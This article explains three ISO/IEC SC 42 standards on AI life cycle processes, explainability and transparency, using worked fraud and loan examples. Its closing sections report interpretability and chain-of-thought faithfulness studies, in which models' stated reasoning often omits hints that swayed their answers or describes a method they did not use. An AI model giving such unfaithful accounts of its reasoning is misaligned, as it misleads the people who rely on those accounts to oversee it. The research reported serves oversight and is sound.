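# The ISO/IEC standards on AI life cycle processes, explainability and transparency (5338, TS 6254 and 12792)

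## The committee, its kinds of document and its basic terms

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 is the international committee that writes standards for artificial intelligence (AI). It is Subcommittee 42 of JTC 1, the Joint Technical Committee for information technology run by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Both organisations bring together national standards bodies. Between December 2023 and November 2025 SC 42 published three documents on how organisations build AI systems, explain them and disclose facts about them. ISO/IEC 5338 covers the processes of a system's life cycle, ISO/IEC TS 6254 covers explainability and interpretability, and ISO/IEC 12792 is a taxonomy of the information that makes a system transparent.

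### Members and working groups

JTC 1 resolved to set up SC 42 at a 2017 plenary meeting in Vladivostok, and the committee first met in Beijing in April 2018, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). Its job is to lead JTC 1's own programme of AI standards and to guide the other ISO and IEC committees that develop applications of AI. The guidance role helps explain why its documents are so general, since a committee on medical devices or road vehicles can take SC 42's terms and methods and add what its own sector needs.

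ISO's management board at first excluded societal concerns from the programme. SC 42 asked the board to end that exclusion at the Beijing meeting, and the board agreed the same year. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024) explains the committee's work by the addition of ethical and societal requirements to technical ones, the involvement of regulators and social scientists as well as engineers, and the growing importance of certification and third-party audit. The plan is partly promotional (it publicises an ISO award and new LinkedIn followers), but the pressures it lists are the ones that led a standards committee to take up explanation and disclosure.

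Each country takes part in SC 42 through one national body, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which also runs the secretariat, or the British Standards Institution (BSI). National bodies join either as participating members, which vote, or as observing members, which follow the work. Companies and individual experts have no vote. ISO counted 31 participating and 16 observing members in December 2020. The 2024 business plan lists 25 observing members but gives the number of participating members as both 40 and 45. The figure of 40 agrees with the total of 65 national bodies given beside it. Other organisations can join as liaisons, which can see documents and comment on them but cannot vote. ISO lists Consumers International, the European Commission and the OECD among them.

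Working groups of experts draft the standards. Working Group 4 (WG 4), on use cases and applications, wrote ISO/IEC 5338. In October 2019, SC 42 gave the group a study item on application guidance from the viewpoint of life cycles and systems engineering, and a year later it approved the project plan for the standard. WG 3, on trustworthiness, wrote TS 6254 and ISO/IEC 12792. The published TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025) defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholder expectations in a verifiable way", and says the characteristics of trustworthiness include transparency, safety, security and privacy.

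### From proposal to publication

ISO numbers the stages of a project. A preliminary stage (00) comes before the proposal for a new document (10), when the national bodies vote on whether to start. A working group then writes one or more working drafts (20). The members of SC 42 comment on the committee draft (30). The national bodies vote and comment on the Draft International Standard, or DIS (40), then vote a last time on the Final Draft International Standard, or FDIS (50), before publication (60).

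The transparency taxonomy went through this whole sequence. SC 42 agreed in October 2021 to ballot the proposal, and the DIS is dated 2 July 2024. The last vote ran from 2 June to 28 July 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), and the standard came out that November, four years after the start. The life cycle standard moved slightly faster. SC 42 agreed in April 2020 to ballot the proposal and approved a project plan that October, and the standard came out in December 2023.

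ISO/IEC 5338 and ISO/IEC 12792 are International Standards, the full form of ISO/IEC standard, which national bodies adopt by vote. TS 6254 is a Technical Specification, a type with a lower approval threshold that ISO and IEC use where a subject is still developing. It goes to a vote as a Draft Technical Specification, without the DIS and FDIS stages. Explainability fits that description well. According to the introduction to TS 6254, industry and academia are still exploring methods, and the field suffers from "a certain terminological inconsistency", with different communities using "explainability", "interpretability" and even "transparency" for the same methods. The shorter route did not make the project quicker. SC 42 agreed to ballot the proposal in October 2020, under a title that mentioned only explainability, and the specification came out almost five years later with "interpretability"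 added to the title.

These dates are also relevant to the standards' contents. SC 42 started all three projects before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in 2024 it was still amending its basic vocabulary to add generative AI concepts.

ISO and IEC also distinguish requirements from guidance. A requirement, marked with the word "shall", is something an organisation must do to claim conformity with the document. Guidance, typically marked with "should" or "can", gives advice or sets out options, and an organisation can depart from it and still conform. A document's type does not determine which of the two it contains. ISO/IEC 5339, on AI applications, is an International Standard whose title describes it as guidance, while SC 42's project on functional safety includes a planned Technical Specification subtitled "Requirements". According to its scope statement, TS 6254 describes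 approaches and methods and gives guidance on when they apply (ISO/IEC, 2025).

All three documents are voluntary. They bind an organisation only where a law or contract requires it, for instance where a hospital makes conformity with a standard a condition of purchase. Legislators also use standards. According to the cover of the final draft of ISO/IEC 12792, such drafts may become standards to which national regulations refer, and the European Union attaches a specific legal benefit to what it calls harmonised standards. An organisation that follows a standard must still obey the law. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 22989:2022* (2022), the British edition of SC 42's vocabulary, states that compliance "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations".

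### The shared vocabulary of ISO/IEC 22989

SC 42 put its basic terms into one International Standard, ISO/IEC 22989, in July 2022. In April 2023 it resolved to ask for free public access to the text, and the request was granted. The committee argued that policy makers, regulators and the public needed the baseline terms, and that free access would "very likely encourage the adoption" of the other standards that refer to them. One of those standards, TS 6254, lists ISO/IEC 22989 as its only normative reference, so some or all of the vocabulary counts as part of TS 6254's own requirements.

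ISO/IEC (2022) define an AI system as an "engineered system" that serves objectives set by people and produces results such as forecasts, decisions, recommendations or content. The definition is wide enough to cover a chatbot, a credit-scoring model and an old-fashioned expert system, which infers answers from knowledge supplied by human specialists. SC 42 explains in the introduction that it uses words such as "understanding" and "decisions" because some AI systems can "rudimentarily simulate such characteristics", and that it does not mean to anthropomorphise them.

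A stakeholder is any individual, group or organisation that can affect a decision or activity, be affected by it, or perceive itself to be affected by it. Someone who wrongly believes that an algorithm rejected their job application is therefore a stakeholder in that algorithm, as are its developer and the employer who bought it.

Transparency builds on this term. In the 2022 wording, a system is transparent when appropriate information about it is "made available" to relevant stakeholders. A note to the definition gives examples of what can be appropriate:

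- the system's features, performance and limitations;
- its components, and the procedures and measures that go with it;
- the goals, choices and assumptions behind its design;
- the sources of its data and the protocols for labelling that data.

A second note warns that an organisation can breach its duties on privacy, security or confidentiality if it discloses certain facts about a system inappropriately. For example, an operator that published a medical system's training records with patients' names would disclose a great deal, but inappropriately. Transparency in this sense therefore does not mean releasing as much as possible. Someone has to judge which information is appropriate and which stakeholders are relevant, because the definition does not specify either.

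When SC 42 later copied the definition into TS 6254, it changed one verb, replacing "made available" with "communicated". A company that posts a technical report in an obscure corner of its website has made the report publicly available but may not have communicated it to anyone.

The 2022 vocabulary defines explainability as a property of the system: the ability to express the "important factors" behind its results in a form that people can understand. ITI (2022), an association of technology companies, adopted the ISO definition in a policy guide. It added that an explanation should give the reason for the system's decision, without arguing that the decision was the best one. For example, a lender's system might list low income and a short credit history as the factors behind a refusal, without addressing whether the refusal was wise. TS 6254 has replaced this definition with one that starts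 from the audience.

ISO/IEC 22989 also divides the life of an AI system into eight stages, in this order:

1. inception
2. design and development
3. verification and validation
4. deployment
5. operation and monitoring
6. continuous validation
7. re-evaluation
8. retirement

Most of these eight stages would suit any engineered product. Continuous validation is the most specific to AI. The same vocabulary defines continuous learning as incremental training while a system is in operation, and this training can change the system's behaviour after testers have approved it. TS 6254 organises its advice on explainability under the same eight headings.

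A stage is a period in a system's existence. A life cycle process is a set of related activities with a purpose and outcomes, and it can run through several stages, as risk management does from inception to retirement. ISO/IEC 5338 describes 33 processes, not a timetable.

### Ways of understanding a model

In machine learning, an algorithm adjusts a model's parameters until the model's behaviour reflects the data. Nobody writes the resulting rules by hand, so the design documents do not contain them. There are several other ways to understand the model's behaviour, and they provide different kinds of information.

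One approach is to build an inherently interpretable model. The draft of TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025) describes such a model as holding its criteria and decision process "in an intelligible way in its structure or content". A short decision tree qualifies, since a person can follow its branches from the input to the result. Access to a model's parameters is not enough, because millions of numbers are not usually intelligible to anyone. SC 42 calls a model that is not inherently interpretable an "opaque box".

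Post hoc explanation analyses a model after training, without changing it. The analysis may be local, such as a measure of how much each input contributed to one prediction, or global, such as a list of rules describing how the model typically behaves. It works on opaque boxes and on other models. Because the explanation is produced separately from the model, it can look convincing and still misstate what the model did.

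Researchers often call the study of a trained network's internal mechanisms "mechanistic interpretability". They try to identify which components carry out which steps of a computation, and they test a proposed mechanism by altering those components and checking whether the output changes as predicted. This can yield causal evidence about the network's processing, but it is laborious and generally requires access to the model's internals.

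### Publication dates and access to the texts

The three documents appeared in this order:

- **20 December 2023:** ISO/IEC 5338, *AI system life cycle processes*. ISO/IEC (2023) list it as an International Standard of 39 pages, at 181 Swiss francs.
- **5 September 2025:** ISO/IEC TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* of AI models and systems, a Technical Specification at 204 Swiss francs.
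- **11 November 2025:** ISO/IEC 12792, *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems*. ISO/IEC (2025) list it as an International Standard of 45 pages, at 181 Swiss francs.

ISO sells the full texts of these three documents, whereas ISO/IEC 22989 is free. Their free previews and samples typically include the contents list, foreword, introduction, scope and some of the definitions. For TS 6254, the free pages of the draft include all thirty definitions and part of the overview that follows. Most of the later numbered clauses are public only as headings.

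## The life cycle standard ISO/IEC 5338, published in 2023

Of the 33 processes in ISO/IEC 5338, SC 42 took thirty from an older engineering standard and added three for AI.

### Extending the existing standards

Two general standards already described life cycle processes before ISO/IEC 5338: ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 for any system that people make, and ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 for software. (IEEE is the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which publishes both jointly with ISO and IEC.) ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering — System life cycle processes* (2023), the current edition of 15288, lets an organisation select the processes it needs, repeat them or run several at once. It does not prescribe a development method.

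Machine-learning teams had their own guides. The best known, the Cross-Industry Standard Process for Data Mining (CRISP-DM), divides a project into six phases. *AI Lifecycle Models Need To Be Revised. An Exploratory Study in Fintech* (2020) still called it the de facto standard after twenty years and compared it with two workflows from Microsoft. *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)* (2020), which proposed a machine-learning process with quality assurance, ended by calling for a standardised process model.

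SC 42 built on the engineering standards instead. The introduction to ISO/IEC's *AI system life cycle processes* (2023) gives the reason, which is that AI systems typically combine AI-specific elements with "traditional elements such as source code and databases". A bank's fraud detector, for instance, contains a trained model, a payments database, an interface for investigators and a good deal of ordinary code. With a separate AI life cycle, the bank would have two sets of procedures for one product. SC 42 expects the integrated approach to be more efficient and easier to adopt. That is plausible for organisations that already work to 15288 or 12207, but less so for a start-up that has never used either.

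The introduction to the August 2023 final draft was more explicit about how to divide the work. An organisation could combine 5338 with 12207 for AI systems in which software elements matter most, and with 15288 for each non-software element. SC 42 dropped those sentences from the published introduction, but the scope still allows organisations to use the older standards for the traditional parts.

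### The 33 processes

SC 42 sorts the processes into three classes:

- **Generic** processes are identical to those in the older standards. The clause on infrastructure management, for example, simply refers the reader to 15288 and 12207.
- **Modified** processes keep their original purpose but come with advice under the heading "AI-specific particularities". In project planning, the advice is to leave room for experiments, because nobody can predict reliably how long it will take to train an acceptable model.
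- **AI-specific** processes have no direct basis in the older standards.

The processes also fall into four groups, which come from 15288. Italics mark the three that 15288 lacks.

| Group | Processes |
|---|---|
| Agreement (2) | acquisition; supply |
| Organisational project-enabling (6) | life cycle model management; infrastructure management; portfolio management; human resource management; quality management; knowledge management |
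| Technical management (8) | project planning; project assessment and control; decision management; risk management; configuration management; information management; measurement; quality assurance |
| Technical (17) | business or mission analysis; stakeholder needs and requirements definition; system requirements definition; system architecture definition; design definition; system analysis; *knowledge acquisition*; *AI data engineering*; implementation; integration; verification; transition; validation; *continuous validation*; operation; maintenance; disposal |

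All three additions fit the definition of an AI-specific process. The Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) collected comments on its own edition of the standard, and these show what the additions involve.

**Knowledge acquisition** means finding and refining knowledge and converting it into a form a system can process. The team identifies the knowledge it needs to create a model, stores it and keeps its origin traceable. The process matters most for heuristic models, which people build from rules or other expert knowledge, but machine-learning teams also need it to choose suitable data.

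**AI data engineering** has nine outcomes, including acquiring the data, preparing separate sets for training and testing, complying with privacy law, producing metadata that makes the data traceable, and retiring data on time.

**Continuous validation** tests a model after deployment. The example life cycle in the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989 includes this stage only for systems that keep learning during use. SC 42 removed that restriction in 5338 because a model that never changes can still become outdated.

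ISO/IEC 5338 has no separate process for training a model. Rob van der Veer explains in *ISO 5338 AI systems standard* (2024) that model engineering fits into the existing implementation process. Van der Veer was the standard's lead author, and his employer, the Software Improvement Group, sells assessments and coaching based on it. On this point his account matches the published text, which places training and retraining under implementation and maintenance.

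### How AI systems differ from other systems

SC 42 lists eight traits that distinguish AI systems. Five are potential autonomy, reliance on data, reliance on expert knowledge, requirements that evolve through iteration, and novelty to many of the people involved. The other three matter most for explanation and disclosure.

The first is "measurable potential decay". A model can become less accurate even if nobody alters it, for two reasons. Data drift is a change in the production data, the inputs that the system receives in use. Concept drift is a change in the correct output for a given input. In statistical notation, where *x* is the input and *y* the correct output, data drift changes P(*x*) and concept drift changes P(*y* | *x*). A model may stay accurate under data drift if the relation it learned also holds for the new inputs, but concept drift makes that relation out of date.

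A team can detect data drift from the inputs alone, often within a day. To detect concept drift, it usually needs the correct outputs, and a bank, for example, may wait weeks for a customer to dispute a payment. SC 42 writes that changes in desired behaviour are "uniquely measurable" for AI models by validating input and output, but this is true only where someone eventually learns the correct output.

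SC 42 also calls the decisions of machine-learning systems "inherently probabilistic", and warns that they are not always correct and that formal testing has limits. The output need not be random, since a fraud model with fixed parameters, for example, will normally give the same payment the same score every time. If its scores are well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 payments scored 0.9 are fraudulent, but the score does not show which of them are legitimate. A tester can therefore report error rates, but cannot guarantee that any particular decision is right.

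The label for the last trait, "incomprehensible", is stronger than its explanation. SC 42 means that nobody explicitly programs the behaviour, in heuristic models as well as trained ones. Stakeholders can therefore find the system harder to predict and explain, which can reduce their trust. A developer also cannot trace a wrongly blocked payment to a faulty line of code. TS 6254 covers methods for explaining such decisions.

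### An invented example: the fraud detector

Suppose a bank deploys a model that flags suspicious card and account payments. (All figures here are invented.) In testing, the model flagged 1,000 payments from one month, of which 800 were fraudulent. Its precision, the share of flagged payments that were fraudulent, was 80%. The bank decides to investigate if precision falls below 70%.

Six months after deployment, the model flags 1,500 payments in a month, and investigators find that 750 are fraudulent, so precision has fallen to 50%. This check is part of continuous validation. The team then finds that 500 of the flagged payments were instant payments, and only 50 of those were fraudulent. Precision on all other payments is still 70%.

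Instant payments have grown from 5% to 30% of all payments, which is data drift. In the training data, 60% of large instant payments to a new recipient were fraudulent. Customers now routinely make such payments for rent and second-hand cars, and the fraudulent share has dropped to 10%. This is concept drift, because the correct answer for the same input has changed.

Under maintenance, the bank decides to retrain the model and meanwhile has staff review flagged instant payments before blocking them. Its data engineers collect and label payments from the preceding three months, but keep the latest month out of the training data. Developers retrain the model as part of implementation. For verification, they run the new version on the month they held back, which contains 975 known frauds. The new version flags 950 payments, of which 741 are fraudulent, so precision is 78%. It catches nine fewer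 frauds than the old version, but raises 209 false alarms instead of 750. A manager accepts that trade-off, the bank deploys the new version, and continuous validation starts again.

Each step can leave a record that is useful later:

| Process | Record the bank could keep |
|---|---|
| Continuous validation | monthly precision, the date it fell below 70%, the type of payment affected |
| Maintenance | the reason for retraining, the interim measure, who approved them |
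| AI data engineering | sources and dates of the data, labelling rules, exclusions |
| Implementation | model version, training settings, unsuccessful experiments |
| Verification | test data, results for both versions, the trade-off accepted |
| Transition | the time at which the new version took over |

If a customer asks why the bank blocked a payment, staff can use these records to see which version of the model made the decision and what its known weaknesses were. They would still need an explanation method to find out why the model gave that payment a high score. The records are more directly useful for disclosure, since they already contain the data sources, test results and known limitations.

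The bank has some freedom over how much of this to do. According to a passage quoted in the Indian comments, organisations must consider AI-specific measurements, such as the probability of an erroneous output, for safety-related systems. SC 42 only recommends them for other systems, such as this detector.

### What an organisation can claim

To conform to 5338, an organisation must implement all the processes, activities and tasks in the standard, except those that are not relevant to the system. It must justify and document each omission. For example, a company that buys a finished system and trains nothing could justify leaving out AI data engineering.

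ISO/IEC 5338 also applies the conformance rules of the two older standards. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 (2023) distinguishes full conformance to outcomes, full conformance to tasks, and tailored conformance. A customer who hears that a supplier "conforms to ISO/IEC 5338" should therefore ask which type of conformance the supplier means and which processes it left out.

Much of the advice on AI is optional. For many of the modified processes, SC 42 writes that it defines no additional activities or tasks, then lists points that organisations "should" consider. The commenter in India counted 19 such places and objected that these points were activities and tasks. The objection has some merit. Under human resource management, for example, an organisation has to maintain the competence of its staff, but reviewing whether they have the skills for AI is only recommended. The same commenter pointed out that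 nobody can use 5338 without the older standards, which is intentional.

Conformity also concerns how an organisation works, and does not require its system to reach a minimum level of performance. The bank could conform even if its detector had 50% precision, as long as it carried out the processes. Van der Veer describes 5338 as a way to structure and improve engineering work, "rather than as a standalone certification framework".

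### The link to ISO/IEC 42001

Organisations that want an AI certificate usually turn to ISO/IEC 42001, which came out in the same month. It sets requirements for an AI management system, which consists of the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and audits an organisation uses to govern its use of AI. In the text of 42001, *Information technology* (ISO/IEC, 2023), SC 42 deliberately avoids specific guidance on management processes, leaving organisations to implement life cycle management with other standards, accepted frameworks or their own experience.

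ISO/IEC 5338 can fill that gap, and its introduction presents it as further detail on the life cycle processes in ISO/IEC 42001. 42001 requires an organisation to define and document its verification and validation measures and the criteria for using them, a requirement that the University of Edinburgh's *Interrelated standards* uses as a teaching example. The bank's 70% threshold would be one such criterion. With 5338, the bank can assign the check to continuous validation and the response to maintenance, and show an auditor the resulting records.

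The link is optional, however, because the only normative reference in 42001 is the vocabulary standard. An organisation can obtain a 42001 certificate without reading 5338. The European standards body CEN adopted 42001 unchanged in March 2026, which may bring 5338 more readers but does not make its use compulsory.

### General-purpose models and agents

Many companies now build products on general-purpose models from other firms. SC 42 started work on 5338 before this was common, but the standard allows separate organisations to be responsible for different stages of the life cycle, and it mentions the supply of data, models and code. A firm that adapts another company's language model and sells the result is both an acquirer and a supplier, and can use both agreement processes.

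Such a firm cannot document how the original developer collected and labelled the training data unless the developer tells it. SC 42 advises suppliers to discuss datasets, monitoring and the correction of poor performance with the acquirer. This is realistic for a bespoke fraud detector, but much less so for a model that a provider offers to millions of customers on standard terms. The provider may also replace the model without changing the product's name. The firm's system would then behave differently without any data drift or concept drift, so its continuous validation would also have to track model versions.

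Agents, which carry out a series of actions with other software, are also hard to validate by their final output alone. The bank can compare a fraud flag with an investigator's finding, but an agent might complete a refund correctly and read a confidential file along the way, which a check of the final output would miss. A team could extend continuous validation to the intermediate actions, but it would have to decide for itself which of them count as errors. The standard's processes are general enough to cover these systems, but their advice suits a model that one organisation trains for one task.

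### Adoption, comparisons and revision

National bodies have adopted the text without changes. Dansk Standard's *Information technology* (2024) is the Danish edition, and INCITS's *AI system life cycle processes* (2024) is the American one. India prepared an identical edition, and Standards New Zealand released the text for public consultation as *Information technology* (2025). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a document that aligns the life cycle stages in its AI Risk Management Framework with those of 5338. Researchers have also begun to build on the standard. *DIP-AI* (2025), a framework for the discovery phase of AI innovation projects, draws on both 12207 and 5338.

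*Towards a Process Reference Model for Machine Learning Applications* (Crespi, Monserrat and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison. Their earlier literature review had found 14 machine-learning life cycle models, few of which covered everything from planning to changes after deployment. They regard 5338 as an important step, but argue that it does not clearly define how to manage changes, assign responsibilities or ensure accountability. Since 5338 has processes for configuration management and maintenance, the criticism must be about how much detail they give. Van der Veer's own advice supports the point about responsibilities, since he tells organisations to assign owners for data quality, validation and release themselves.

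Crespi and colleagues propose dividing the work more finely. Where 5338 has one process for AI data engineering, they have eight, and for data cleaning they specify inputs, outputs, a responsible role and six practices. They also note that no standard yet defines how to assess the maturity of machine-learning processes. However, they compared documents and did not measure whether teams that follow 5338 build better systems.

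The 2023 edition remains current, but two documents it relies on are being revised. SIST (2025), the Slovenian standards body, held a public enquiry on the generative AI amendment to the vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989. The new terms do not automatically apply to 5338, because it cites the 2022 edition of that standard by date. SC 42 is also drafting a second amendment to ISO/IEC 23053, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML)*. This amendment will apply to 5338 as soon as it is published, since 5338 cites 23053 without a date.

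## The explainability specification ISO/IEC TS 6254 of 2025 and interpretability research

SC 42 had to decide what counts as an explanation before it could advise anyone on explaining an AI system, and specialists disagreed about this from the start.

### The London workshop of January 2023

On 11 January 2023 the AI Standards Hub, a British initiative, brought 21 people to the Alan Turing Institute in London to comment on early drafts of TS 6254 and ISO/IEC 12792. According to the Hub's *Event review*, they came from companies, government, regulators, civil society and universities. Adam Leon Smith and Lauriane Aufrant, who were both working on the standards, led the session. Aufrant had told a webinar a month earlier that TS 6254 would survey existing methods and classify their properties, so the form of the document was already fairly clear. The participants spent most of their time on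 definitions.

They proposed four, which the Hub posted for comment in the AI Standards Hub's *Output from workshop on ISO/IEC standards for AI transparency and explainability*:

- **Transparency:** the availability to stakeholders of "meaningful, faithful, comprehensive, accessible and understandable information" about a system.
- **Interpretability:** how easily a stakeholder can comprehend the system's objective, the reasons for its behaviour and whether it is working as it should.
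- **Explainability (policy):** the ability to give stakeholders useful explanatory information beyond the system's results, such as documentation of its development or a statement of its limits.
- **Explainability (algorithms):** the capability of a system to "correctly produce the reasons for its own behavior".

"Explainability" thus had two meanings, and the policy meaning overlapped heavily with transparency.

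A commenter on the Hub's forum objected that the proposals did not separate interpretability from explainability clearly enough. In the commenter's view, a model is interpretable if experts in the subject can understand its inner workings and predict its output fairly easily, while explainability means applying a second algorithm to a black-box model to find out what that model has learned. The difference matters because a post hoc explanation can misstate what the model did.

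Smith promised to pass the comment on, but expected other experts to reject prediction as a general test. He thought understanding an explanation was different from being able to predict an output. That seems right, since a doctor can follow the reasons for an unusual diagnosis without having been able to predict it.

### "Explainability" as the umbrella term

ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) uses "explainability" as an "umbrella term" for methods that go by several names. SC 42 chose this broad definition to help organisations comply with regulations, whichever name a regulator uses.

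Under the published definition, a system is explainable if "a given human audience" can understand why it behaves as it does. A credit model can therefore be explainable to its developers but not to credit applicants. According to a note, explainability methods can also enable people to form an interpretation without receiving an explanation, so the term also covers inherently interpretable models.

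In the March 2025 draft, ISO/IEC keep the commenter's distinction at a lower level by defining intrinsic interpretability and post hoc explanation separately. They also define "simulatability", the ability of humans to apply a system's criteria mentally and obtain its output, which made prediction by a human one property among several.

The workshop's algorithmic definition required a system to produce its reasons correctly. The 2025 definition drops the word "correctly" and requires only that the audience can comprehend the reasons. According to the draft's overview, those reasons can be either rationales or justifications, and a justification need not describe what the system did.

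The umbrella term has not ended the confusion over names. *Global guidance set to drive trust and transparency in AI decision-making* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, calls the specification *Making AI Systems Decision-Making Transparent*. It also cites an IBM fairness toolkit as evidence of the value of explainable AI, although SC 42 places fairness frameworks outside the specification's scope. INCITS's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2026) is an identical American edition of the specification.

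### Rationale and justification

The free pages of the published text stop after the definition of explainability. The definitions that follow are public only in the March 2025 draft, so SC 42 may have changed their wording before publication. It probably kept most of the list, since the published definition of explainability still refers to "behaviour" as term 3.22, the same number as in the draft.

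To see how the terms fit together, suppose a lender's system applies two rules in order. It first refuses anyone who missed three or more payments in the past year, then refuses any remaining applicant who earns less than £1,500 a month. One applicant has missed four payments and earns £1,300, so the system refuses her under the first rule and never checks her income.

| Term | Meaning in the draft | In the loan example |
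|---|---|---|
| Decision process | the steps and criteria with which the system analyses an input and chooses a decision | the two rules, in their order |
| Cause | any circumstance that can lead to a given decision | three or more missed payments; an income below £1,500 |
| Rationale | the information or analysis on which the system's decision in fact rests | four missed payments |
| Justification | information sufficient to choose the decision, whether or not the system used it | an income of £1,300 |
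| Explanation | a rationale or justification in a form that humans can understand | the refusal letter |
| Interpretation | what a person arrives at on understanding a rationale or justification | the applicant's understanding of the refusal |
| Behavioural accuracy | how well the outcomes to which an explanation leads match the system's actual decisions | whether the reason in the letter leads to a refusal |

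If the letter cites her income, it gives a justification rather than a rationale. The letter could still be true, because her income is below the minimum and would have been enough for a refusal. But she might find a better-paid job, apply again and be refused again because of the missed payments.

Justifications are still useful. If the letter mentioned only the missed payments, the applicant could pay on time for a year and then fail the income rule. She needs both facts to plan her next application. An auditor who wants to know whether the system refused her for an acceptable reason needs the rationale. SC 42 therefore had good reason to allow both kinds of account, provided that people know which one they are getting.

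An explanation can predict most decisions correctly and still give the wrong reason for many of them. Suppose the lender refuses 40 of 100 applicants, 25 because they fail the payment rule and 15 because they fail the income rule. Twenty of the 25 also earn less than £1,500. The explanation "this lender refuses people who earn less than £1,500" then correctly predicts 35 refusals and all 60 approvals. It is 95% accurate, although income decided only 15 of the 40 refusals.

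Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean that an explanation matches the process that actually produced the output. The draft does not define faithfulness, but its vocabulary can describe one common failure, presenting a justification as if it were a rationale.

### Roles, stages and methods

Most of the specification concerns who needs an explanation and how to provide it. The contents list in ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) has separate headings for the objectives of ten groups: users, developers, product or service providers, platform providers, system integrators, data providers, evaluators, auditors, AI subjects and relevant authorities. The refused applicant would be an AI subject. According to the introduction, for example, developers may want to find and fix bugs, users may want to decide how far to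 rely on a system, and service providers may want to show that they comply with the law.

SC 42 then goes through the eight life cycle stages and treats explainability as a component to develop, evaluate and deploy. For each of those three activities, it adds a second heading on what explainability contributes to the activity. For instance, the lender's developers could build a tool that lists the reasons for each refusal, and use it to discover that the system reads a data field incorrectly. Evaluation of the component takes up about two pages, while operation, continuous validation, re-evaluation and retirement share roughly one. That is brief, given that an explanation tool can become misleading when the lender retrains its model.

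A taxonomy of properties follows. SC 42 describes an explanation need by seven properties:

- the expertise of the audience
- the activity for which someone needs the explanation
- the scope of the information
- completeness
- depth
- the reasoning path
- whether the explanation is implicit or explicit

The applicant might need a short text about one decision, while the auditor might need statistics on all decisions. The taxonomy also covers the forms an explanation can take, from numbers to interactive tools, and the technical constraints of each method.

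The methods themselves fall into four families:

- **Empirical analysis** includes error analysis, datasets designed for analysis, and ablation, which usually means removing part of a model or its input and measuring the effect.
- **Post hoc methods**, both local and global, receive the most space, at about nine pages.
- **Inherently interpretable components** include "legible" models, "meaningful" models and models with explicit knowledge.
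- **Architecture- and task-driven methods** include multi-step processing, richer outputs and "rationale generation as auxiliary output".

The last of these headings fits poorly with the definitions. As the draft defines the term, a text that a system generates alongside its decision is a rationale only if the decision is based on what the text describes.

An informative annex covers concerns and limitations. In the draft, its subheadings on human cognitive biases include confirmation bias, over-interpretation and misinterpretation. Others cover security and privacy, information overload, and excessive persuasion, so SC 42 evidently did not assume that a convincing explanation is a good one.

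### How a language model added 36 and 59

Anyone with access to the code can find the rationale for the lender's two rules. A large neural network has no such list of rules, so researchers have to infer its decision process from experiments.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from their employer, Anthropic. Because single neurons in such a model usually serve several unrelated functions, the researchers trained a more readable "replacement model" with 30 million features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. For a given prompt, they traced how these features influenced one another in producing the output. This gave them a hypothesis about the original model, which they tested by changing its internal activity. For example, when the model was asked for the capital of the state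 containing Dallas, they replaced its representation of Texas with that of California, and the output changed from Austin to Sacramento.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) also describes how the model added 36 and 59 using parallel paths. One path estimated the size of the sum, another worked out the exact last digit, and the model combined them to reach 95. But when the researchers asked how it had found the answer, its reply described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from text written by people but had to develop its own way of doing it.

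In the draft's terms, the model's reply is a justification. Carrying the 1 is enough to reach 95, and it gives the model's answer for every sum the model gets right, so the explanation would have high behavioural accuracy. It is not the rationale, because the model apparently added the numbers another way. Testing the explanation on more sums would not have revealed that difference in method.

The method has serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose successful cases to publish. Even in those cases, they saw only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic reported that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of tens of words, so a lender could not examine thousands of refusals that way.

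### Tests of written reasoning

Reasoning models write a long text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If that text were a reliable rationale for the answer, nobody would need to trace circuits to find out why the model gave it.

Chen and colleagues tested this in May 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. They used six types of hint, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, with questions from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in only 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones.

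Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models. He asked each model 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. One hint attributed that answer to a Stanford professor, and another claimed that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the suggested answer. He then used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

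In 10,276 cases where a hint influenced the model, the models acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was only weakly related to model size. It also varied widely by type of hint. The models acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of hints about an earlier conversation.

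These figures depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of influential hints in Young's test, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. When he classified his own cases using keywords and a panel of three other models, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for Qwen3.5-27B rose from 68.3% to 98.9%.

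Users who see only a model's final answer also often miss information that its reasoning contained. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the chain of thought with the final answer in the same experiments. In 55.4% of 10,506 cases, the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. The share was 93.0% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. The prompts asked the models only to select an answer, so these omissions do not show that the models were concealing anything.

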